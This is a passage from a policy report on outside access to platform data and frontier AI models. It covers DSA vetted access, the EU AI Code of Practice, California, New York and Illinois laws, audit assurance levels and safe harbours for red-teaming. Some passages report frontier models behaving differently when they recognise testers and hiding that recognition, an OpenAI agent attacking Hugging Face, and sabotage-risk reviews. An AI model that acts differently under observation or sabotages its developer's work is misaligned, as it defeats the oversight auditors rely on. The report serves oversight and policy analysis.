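Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the failure. They prepared the application like a bid for research funding, but it was a legal request that a company might challenge in court. They now think a university should treat it as an institutional application and involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. Few researchers have easy access to all of these people. A doctoral student working alone has little chance, given that this team failed even though two of its three members took part in an official pilot on Article 40.

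AlgorithmWatch also applied in the first week, sending its application to the German coordinator. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it says it wants to know how many people visit a website after a Google search and how many read only the AI-written summary at the top of the page. It also doubted the summaries' accuracy, because several it received in September 2025 still named Olaf Scholz as the German chancellor.

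Vermeulen and Lemoine treat this study as an example of vetted access in use, but AlgorithmWatch has described only making a request. If Weller was right that the coordinators had approved nothing by mid-September, AlgorithmWatch still had no data from Google almost 11 months after it applied. It had made an earlier request on 17 February 2024, about the use of chatbots before that June's European Parliament elections, which were over long before the procedure for answering such requests existed.

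### What counts as data

Even an approved researcher may disagree with the company about what data it must provide. The DSA defines personal data by reference to the GDPR but does not define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies use this gap to narrow the term to numerical, anonymous data sets they have already prepared. The study examined the legal texts, ten submissions to the Commission's consultation on the access rules, and the catalogues in which companies must now list the data they hold.

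The companies disagreed. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative data sets, while X objected to providing raw data at all. Meta argued that companies should not have to create data they do not already have, for example by building new software to record what users do. This is the most reasonable of the objections, since a right to existing records is different from a right to have a company carry out research. But a company could exploit such a rule by not recording things that might embarrass it.

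The Commission's final rules take a broad view of what counts as data. Their examples include users' profiles and viewing histories, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, the results of A/B tests (experiments that show different versions of a feature to different groups) and logs of changes to moderation systems. The list is in a recital, so it is not binding, but it would support the Belgian psychologist's request if TikTok claimed that its experiments were not data.

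The catalogues vary a lot. Annabell found that Meta and Google mainly linked to existing tools and data sets, and that TikTok, Amazon and Temu listed mostly numerical measures. Zalando, the fashion retailer, offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents about moderation. Weller called the catalogues superficial. Researchers may ask for data that a catalogue leaves out, but they have to guess that the data exist.

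ChatGPT, a very large service since August 2026, will make the question harder, because most of its records are of private conversations. The table shows how the Commission's examples might apply.

| Material | What a researcher could learn | Closest example in the rules | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What people ask, for instance how often they seek medical advice | Interaction data | They contain intimate personal details |
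| Outputs | How often real users get false answers | Records of the content that individuals saw | They may repeat what the user disclosed |
| Usage logs | Which sources ChatGPT retrieved, which links people followed and how long they stayed | Engagement histories | They could identify people if they are too detailed |
| Ranking rules | Why ChatGPT cites one newspaper and not another | Data on content recommendations | They are trade secrets, or are not "data" |
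| Tests of new versions | Whether a change made answers less accurate | A/B test results | They reveal plans for future products |

A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives German voters false information can type in questions and check the answers, though companies' terms may restrict systematic testing. But only OpenAI's records could show her which questions real voters ask, how they phrase them and how many of them receive a false answer. An error about an obscure postal voting rule matters much more if 50,000 people ask about it in the week before an election.

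She might not need anyone's full conversations. OpenAI could count the questions about voting and report how many led to a search, which would reveal very little about any individual. But if it had never sorted conversations by subject, it could argue, as Meta did, that she was asking it to create new data. The Irish regulator could then let her sort and analyse a sample of conversations herself in a secure environment, with names removed. This would give her better evidence, because she would not depend on OpenAI's idea of what counts as a question about voting. It would also expose more private material, since people often identify themselves in what they write.

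Ranking rules raise a different problem, because a company could claim that they are software or internal policy, not data. But the Commission's examples of data include information on how moderation systems work and "changelogs", which are closer to documentation than to statistics. If data includes such documentation, OpenAI would have to provide at least a record of when it changed how ChatGPT chooses its sources. A researcher could compare those dates with the traffic that news sites received from ChatGPT.

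OpenAI might also dispute how much of ChatGPT the right covers. If the DSA's special duties extend only to its search feature, a researcher would have a weaker claim to conversations in which ChatGPT did not search the web.

### Who controls access

AI Now warned in 2023 that laws on data access can make companies the gatekeepers of research about themselves. A company that decides who may study it can favour friendly academics, delay critical ones and still advertise its openness. X's record on public data supports this criticism, although TikTok has used the same power differently.

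The DSA addresses this problem in its procedure for non-public data, where a public authority makes the decisions. Under that procedure, X would have no say in whether DRI was a proper research organisation. The procedure also removes a conflict of interest, because the Irish regulator, unlike TikTok, has no reason to fear an unflattering study of TikTok.

Companies still have some influence. They write the catalogues that researchers use to decide what to request, and they are often the only ones who know whether a data set is complete. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's existing research API as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy", and a vetted researcher who received data with similar gaps might not notice them. A company may also run the secure environment itself, in which case it would hold logs of everything researchers did there, including which hypotheses they tested and dropped.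 The rules allow a regulator to avoid this by choosing an environment run by someone else.

Researchers may also worry about who learns their names. The public summary of a request does not have to name them, but the regulator can give their names to the company if the company needs them to provide access. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that a committee of the US House of Representatives has published the names of European disinformation researchers, and that the US has imposed sanctions on some people involved in enforcing the DSA. A researcher who hopes to work in the United States might reasonably decide not to apply for data access.

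So far, the DSA's answer to AI Now has mainly been to move control over access from companies to regulators. The regulators have better motives, but they had not approved any requests in almost a year, while some companies had been approving requests for public data throughout. The delay may come from setting up a new procedure, in which case approvals should become faster once regulators have published a few successful requests for others to copy. If it comes from the amount of proof each application needs, only large universities are likely to benefit. The Commission is responsible for making companies comply with approved requests, but it cannot start until a coordinator sends one.

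### Scraping

Researchers can avoid both gatekeepers by scraping, which means using software to collect what a website shows its visitors. They choose what to collect, and the company cannot quietly leave out inconvenient records. But most large platforms forbid scraping in their terms of service, and a company that detects it can block the researcher's account or sue. Meta's action against the New York University researchers in 2021 showed how easily a company can stop such work.

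Article 40(12) of the DSA requires companies to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but does not mention scraping. The Commission interprets it as limiting what companies can forbid. In its decision against X, it objected that the company's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. If the General Court upholds that part of the decision, very large services will find it difficult to enforce such bans against researchers who meet the conditions. The protection would still not cover smaller platforms or private conversations with a chatbot, and researchers would have to follow data protection law when handling the data they collected.

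Researchers in the United States have less certainty. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech, for allegedly breaking X's terms of service. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed. The group had still needed lawyers to defend research on posts that anyone could read, and a smaller organisation might have given up when it received the first legal letter.

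The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which a group of US senators first proposed in 2021, would have dealt with both problems. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, would have reviewed research proposals, and platforms would have had to give data to the researchers it approved. The bill would also have protected researchers from lawsuits for collecting public information, as long as they took steps to safeguard people's privacy. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, but Congress has not passed it.

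The protection from lawsuits could have helped researchers sooner than the right to data, because no one would have had to process an application. An American academic can apply under the DSA for data to study how TikTok affects teenagers in Belgium, but without the bill has no comparable right for teenagers in Ohio.

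## How the combination applies to developers of the most capable AI models

The DSA and the hiring laws deal with products that people already use. Lawmakers also worry about the risks that the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, pose before their release. A model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or thieves might steal it from the company that trained it. Usage records reveal little about these risks, so assessors, auditors and regulators have to study the model and the company that built it.

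### Assessment under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In the AI Act, unlike in the DSA, this term refers to risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

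Since August 2025 these providers have had four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

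Article 55 sets no threshold for how dangerous a model has to be before its provider should hold it back. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that follow it can use it to show compliance with the Act, while others have to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers Article 55.

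Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Under the Code, the developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each, it defines tiers of risk and decides which it would accept. For cyberattacks, a model that helps an expert work faster might fall into one tier, and a model that can break into a well-defended network on its own might fall into a higher one. The developer then tests the model, allows a margin for error, and compares the result with the tiers. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

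The developer explains all this in a model report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In the report, the developer must justify its decision to release the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests, so that officials can judge the quality of the tests for themselves. The developer must update the report if its reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

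This design is better than the DSA's in one respect. A developer that has written down its limits beforehand will find it harder to call an unfavourable result "medium", although it still writes those limits itself. The public also sees less than under the DSA, because the Code requires developers to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

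### Outside evaluators under the Code

Besides running its own tests, a signatory to the Code must have qualified, independent evaluators examine the model for systemic risks, and the model report must include their reports where available. The Code does not require an audit like the DSA's, in which an outside firm gives a conclusion on each of the company's obligations.

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The second exception is understandable, since a developer can't appoint evaluators who aren't available, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the duty.

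Under the Code, evaluation teams should get, where appropriate, the model's internal signals, the reasoning it writes before answering, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument, much of which will be about security.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states now regulate largely the same companies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to resemble it, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that closely matches both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer whose model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations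 to train would have to complete an assessment under EU law but would not be covered by the three state laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Summary of risk assessments when a model is released | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluation of the model | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | The same | The same |
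| Independent audit of compliance | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

The California and New York laws require assessment and disclosure but let the developer decide whether outsiders test its model. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider had examined its model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea behind California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify what they say. It also says that California needs a stronger system of evaluation, which implies that the means of verification are not ready.

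Illinois is the first state to require an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

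Like a DSA audit, this audit partly measures the developer against its own benchmarks, because one of the main duties it checks is following the developer's own safety framework. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which barely exist for frontier models.

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported in September that California's governor had signed two bills on AI auditing. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by a group that campaigned for such laws, says that SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for verification organisations, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing, which could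 lead to a bill in early 2027. California will regulate auditors of frontier models but not require developers to hire one. Illinois does require developers to hire one, but it relies on standards that others have yet to write.

The state laws also cover fewer kinds of harm than the EU's. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York sets the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to Levi and colleagues. Neither definition would cover a chatbot that made thousands of teenagers emotionally dependent on it, however much harm it did overall. The EU's Code only partly covers such effects.

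### Who may test a model

Several kinds of outsider test frontier models, and their legal positions differ a great deal.

| Tester | Legal footing | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | Its power to evaluate models under the AI Act | Not without risking a fine |
| Government institutes in the US and UK | Mostly voluntary agreements with developers | Formally yes, though refusing a government can have other costs |
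| Evaluators that the developer hires or invites | A contract | Yes, and it can negotiate the terms |
| Academics, journalists and other users | The product's terms of service | Yes, by closing their accounts |

The table omits vetted researchers under the DSA because their right of access covers data about a service. They might use it to learn which questions people ask ChatGPT about elections, but it would not let them test OpenAI's next model before release.

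Most outside testing therefore depends on the developer's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, while a few got early or deeper access. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when they tested, what they tested and what they published. Companies sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers could not ask them what they had done.

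### What each level of access can establish

In the most basic form of access, called black-box access, an auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves. Black-box access works on any model and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets than deeper access does. An auditor can also repeat a query thousands of times, which is hard to do with a human decision-maker.

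*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box tests, though useful, leave too much undetected. Part of the problem is that rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 1,000 requests of a certain type. An auditor who sends 500 such requests has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999 to the power of 500). Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 requests. If users send a million such requests a day, the model will give a thousand dangerous answers daily on average. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's requests resemble those of real attackers, who will keep rewording a request until something works.

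Deeper access lets an auditor look for failures more directly. Casper and colleagues think auditors need access both to a model's inner workings and to information about how the company built and tested it. The table applies their argument to the question of whether a model could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can establish | What stays hidden |
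|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask for help with attacks in many different ways | That the product gave dangerous help, if it did | Whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it |
| Partial internals | Switch off the filters, read the model's reasoning, see the probabilities behind its words | How dangerous the model is if the filters fail | Abilities that the model does not show under ordinary questioning |
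| Weights | Retrain the model, search its internal signals, compute the inputs most likely to defeat its safeguards | What a thief with a copy could do, and weaknesses that questioning would miss | Whether the developer has another, more dangerous model |
| Company documents and staff | Read internal tests and incident reports, inspect training data, question engineers | Whether the company picked its best results or trained the model on the test questions | Whatever the company keeps out of its records |

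These forms of access work best together. An auditor with the weights but no documents might spend a month finding a weakness that the company's engineers had already recorded, while an auditor with only documents has to take them on trust. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless as none because auditors primarily need access to people.

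Another reason to distrust questioning alone is that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, according to an August 2026 report by the non-profit laboratory Transluce. When its researchers changed only the identity of the person asking, the differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously and to reason at greater length. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect.

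This matters for audits because an evaluator's questions are often recognisable as tests. Chiodo concludes that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations finds problems only after they have happened. Both have a point, and testing and sampling could complement each other, but auditors cannot learn from either how a model that recognises tests would behave in a situation that has not arisen yet.

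### AVERI's four levels of assurance

When audits vary this much in depth, readers need to know how much confidence each one justifies. Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors propose a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Under their proposal, auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet outside standards.

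They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about risks elsewhere. An auditor might correctly conclude that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's own staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards. The chatbot might also become less safe a week after the audit, when the company lets it use a new tool. Or the public interface might be secure while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take the model without its filters.

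The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it would miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company conceals | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
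| AAL-2 | Months; partial internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff do not follow | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; the weights of all models and a continuous view of important decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
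| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

After three weeks of queries, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor would also confirm that customers are using the same model it examined, which an AAL-1 auditor largely takes on trust. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases such as an agreement between the US and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

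Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want audit conclusions to expire. The DSA requires only a yearly audit, but an auditor of a frontier AI company might review its management once or twice a year, examine each major release separately, and use automated monitoring to notice smaller changes.

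Under one proposal, an auditor would draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, which means holding the refusal against the company. A DSA auditor can instead issue a disclaimer of opinion.

The scale's main practical benefit would be to discourage vague claims about audits. A company could no longer advertise that outsiders had "audited" its model without saying whether they had spent three weeks asking it questions or two years reading its logs. But the levels measure only how thorough an audit was. A company could get terrible results in an AAL-3 audit, and the public might still mistake the level for a safety rating.

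### Cost, security and people

Cost is the weakest of the usual objections for the largest developers. Illinois requires audits only of companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost the smallest of these 0.2% of its revenue. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so a developer that expected a harsh report would save little or nothing by having the audit. Its reason to comply would be to avoid embarrassment and the larger fines for later violations. Cost matters more if only some companies agree to audits, because careful developers would then pay for scrutiny that their competitors avoid.

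Security is a more serious problem, because an auditor who can copy a model's weights is one more person from whom a foreign government could steal them. Even a list of the model's weaknesses would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as advisers already do in corporate mergers, and that different auditors see different parts of the evidence. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip where the auditor can run tests without seeing the weights and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

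Qualified people are the scarcest resource. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Developers and auditors compete for the same people, and the field is so small that nearly everyone has worked with nearly everyone else. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Several people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate models, and would benefit if governments adopted its proposal.

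These connections have become a political issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One example concerned METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR investigated an incident in which an OpenAI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a lead investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers.

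Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people who could do the work. Contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems and have fewer personal ties to the leading laboratories, but they want clients too. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing relationships and requiring a gap between jobs, which seems more realistic than looking for experts with no ties to companies such as OpenAI. They would also stop companies from paying their own auditors at AAL-3 and above. Below that level, most of the audits they call "third-party" would be second-party audits under the definition used here.

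### What outsiders have examined so far

Some of the clearest published results come from government institutes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The center could test the product only because OpenAI cooperated, but the case shows how useful a skilled outsider can be and how quickly a company can act on a specific finding.

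Reviews of a company's reasoning are rarer. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR reviewed it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not zero, but disagreed with some of the arguments and asked for better evidence. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. DSA auditors have rarely challenged a platform's reasoning about risk in this way.

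Pressure for more such work grew in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to verify the slowdown. Later that month, six developers signed an accord at the White House that included independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as continuing the US policy of self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

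The companies and their evaluators have also argued about what evaluators can publish. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this to protect their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

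METR's terms with Anthropic are better than those of most earlier arrangements. According to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. That last right is valuable. When X redacted its risk assessment, no one who had seen the full text was free to tell readers whether the cuts were reasonable.

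But Anthropic still decides what falls into each category, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement. Working inside the company also carries risks. Chiodo worries that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Financial regulators face a similar problem when they station examiners inside banks. Rotating the evaluators would help, but they would leave just as they begin to understand the company.

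A shared standard would make these private arrangements easier to compare. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling one on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US securities industry's self-regulator for brokers. Such a body could set common tests and pay evaluators from a shared fund so that no developer could dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome result, although its members would still be the companies it tested.

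### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Most people who find faults in AI models have no contract with the developer. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a chatbot gives suicidal teenagers information about suicide methods. She has to pose as a teenager and ask for it, many times and in many ways. Her requests look like misuse to the company's automated monitoring. The company may close her account halfway through the study, and its terms of service may give it grounds to sue her.

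Something similar happened to the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce stills from well-known films. Midjourney suspended his account, and then others he opened to continue the tests. A company can stop research by suspending accounts, without winning a lawsuit or even threatening one.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) propose that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow reasonable rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for the same conduct. The psychologist needs both, because the legal promise would be of little use to her if the company closed her account.

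Because criminals would also claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a university, could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts they close. Advance vetting protects the company better, but someone must again decide who counts as a researcher. An appeal is open to anyone, including an artist with no university affiliation, but it may come too late to save the study. Companies could reasonably offer both.

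A safe harbour would also place very little burden on developers compared with an audit, since they would not have to open their records or hire anyone. However, it would not give the psychologist deeper access. She could show that a chatbot had given a dangerous answer, but not how often it does so with real teenagers or whether the company already knew.

The EU's Code has adopted part of the idea. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the models and publishing the results. The evaluators must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The ban on retaliation protects only evaluators whom the company has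 accepted under its own published criteria, so it would not have helped Southen. The company can normally delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer if publishing sooner would materially increase the risk.

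## Where the parts fail to connect, and proposals to connect them

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Every part of the DSA had already dealt with these advertisements in some way, but they kept appearing. Meta had assessed the risk and hired an auditor to check its work, outside researchers had counted the advertisements, and the Commission had been investigating since April 2024.

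### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Many of these advertisements use AI-generated video to make a famous person appear to recommend an investment. McNamara, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law*, describe one in which Germany's defence minister seems to promise that a government programme will "secure profits" for every citizen. Viewers who leave a phone number get a call from a supposed adviser, who asks for a first deposit of perhaps €250. A fake trading platform then shows them large profits, which persuades them to pay in more. They discover the fraud when they try to withdraw their money.

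According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements generated billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, which "remained largely unchanged" over its first four annual assessments. The Commission thinks Meta did not properly assess how severe or likely the risk was, or study scammers' recurring tactics. It also says Meta failed to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them.

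The findings are not final, and Meta can still contest them. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Meta "firmly" rejected them.

The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that Meta's published assessments did not meaningfully consider how Meta's own features could encourage harmful use. One such feature is personalised advertising. According to internal documents obtained by Reuters, it makes people who click on a scam ad likely to see more scam ads. An assessment that treats scams purely as something criminals do to the platform would miss this.

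The first audit did not fill the gap. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions by its auditor, EY, showed full compliance and that none was adverse. That percentage leaves out 14 of the 68 provisions, including the main duties on systemic risk, on which EY gave no conclusion because of the Commission's investigation. EY found full compliance on about 72% of all 68. Meta said that more than 40 of its employees had spent over 20,000 hours supporting the audit, but the public still had no auditor's opinion on whether Meta was managing the risk of scams.

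Outsiders learned more from Meta's Ad Library, the public database of advertisements that the DSA requires. *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025), a study for Austria's Digital Services Coordinator, found 634,000 fraudulent or problematic advertisements there in three months, with more than a billion views in the EU. About 71% were for online gambling and only 13% for investment fraud, so the total includes many that most people would not call scams. But a keyword search finds only the advertisements whose wording the researchers guessed, and they treat their figures as a minimum. Meta had removed 62% of the advertisements by the time the researchers collected the data, but many ran for only a few days or hours, so some removals may have come too late to protect anyone.

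The Ad Library was unreliable. Meta did not verify who paid for an advertisement, and some scammers had entered "facebook" as the payer. Some records disappeared, although the DSA requires companies to keep them for a year. Searches for certain celebrities' names returned nothing even when the researchers knew such advertisements existed, so they had to drop those names from the study. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission had earlier accused Meta of not giving researchers adequate access to public data.

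Reuters documents described in Carrier Management (2025) show that Meta managed what people would find in the library, although some of the library's faults may be ordinary software problems. When Japanese regulators began checking the library for scams, Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. They wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later added the tactic to a playbook for other markets, including Europe. A spokesman replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as the library. But a regulator who used those searches as a sample would still have overestimated the improvement, because Meta had deleted scams from that sample first.

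Meta had much better figures than any outsider. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints articles based on the same documents. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users worldwide 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta says that the documents give a selective view and that the revenue estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive". An auditor could have tested even a rough estimate if its uncertainties were explained.

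The European Commission lists its evidence as public sources, Meta's replies to its questions, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. It does not mention the audits, nor did it in its July findings against Meta. Complaints and outside research seem to have been more useful to it than the yearly audits that Meta paid for.

The table pairs the main breaks between the parts of the regime with proposals for repairing them.

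| Break | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Auditors have no agreed standard of harm | Narrower questions and common measures |
| Reports are yearly, but systems change weekly | Repeated checks without notice |
| Organisations that use AI lack the developer's information | Controlled access to the developer's system |
| Researchers cannot see the evidence behind an audit | A register of audits, and inspection of auditors' files |
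| User thresholds leave out small services | Audits that follow complaints, whatever the service's size |
| A finding brings no money to the person harmed | Refunds from banks, which can then claim against platforms |

### A standard of harm

DSA auditors still have no agreed standard for judging how companies handle systemic risks. The European Board for Digital Services could help supply one through its yearly reports. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first report, argues that the Board needs to examine companies' assessments critically and draw on in-depth outside research.

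Raji and colleagues propose giving auditors more precise questions. Whether an advertising system breaks a particular provision of US housing law, for example, is easier to determine than whether it is biased. They cite evidence from other fields that clear standards help. Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors after their standards became more rule-based. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code.

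For scams, an auditor could measure what share of the advertisements people see are fraudulent. The auditor could draw 10,000 views at random from Meta's records and have trained reviewers judge each advertisement. If 100 were scams, the rate would be about 1%, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points either way. If the rate was the same a year later, the auditor could report that Meta's measures had made no visible difference, without first having to decide what Article 35 means.

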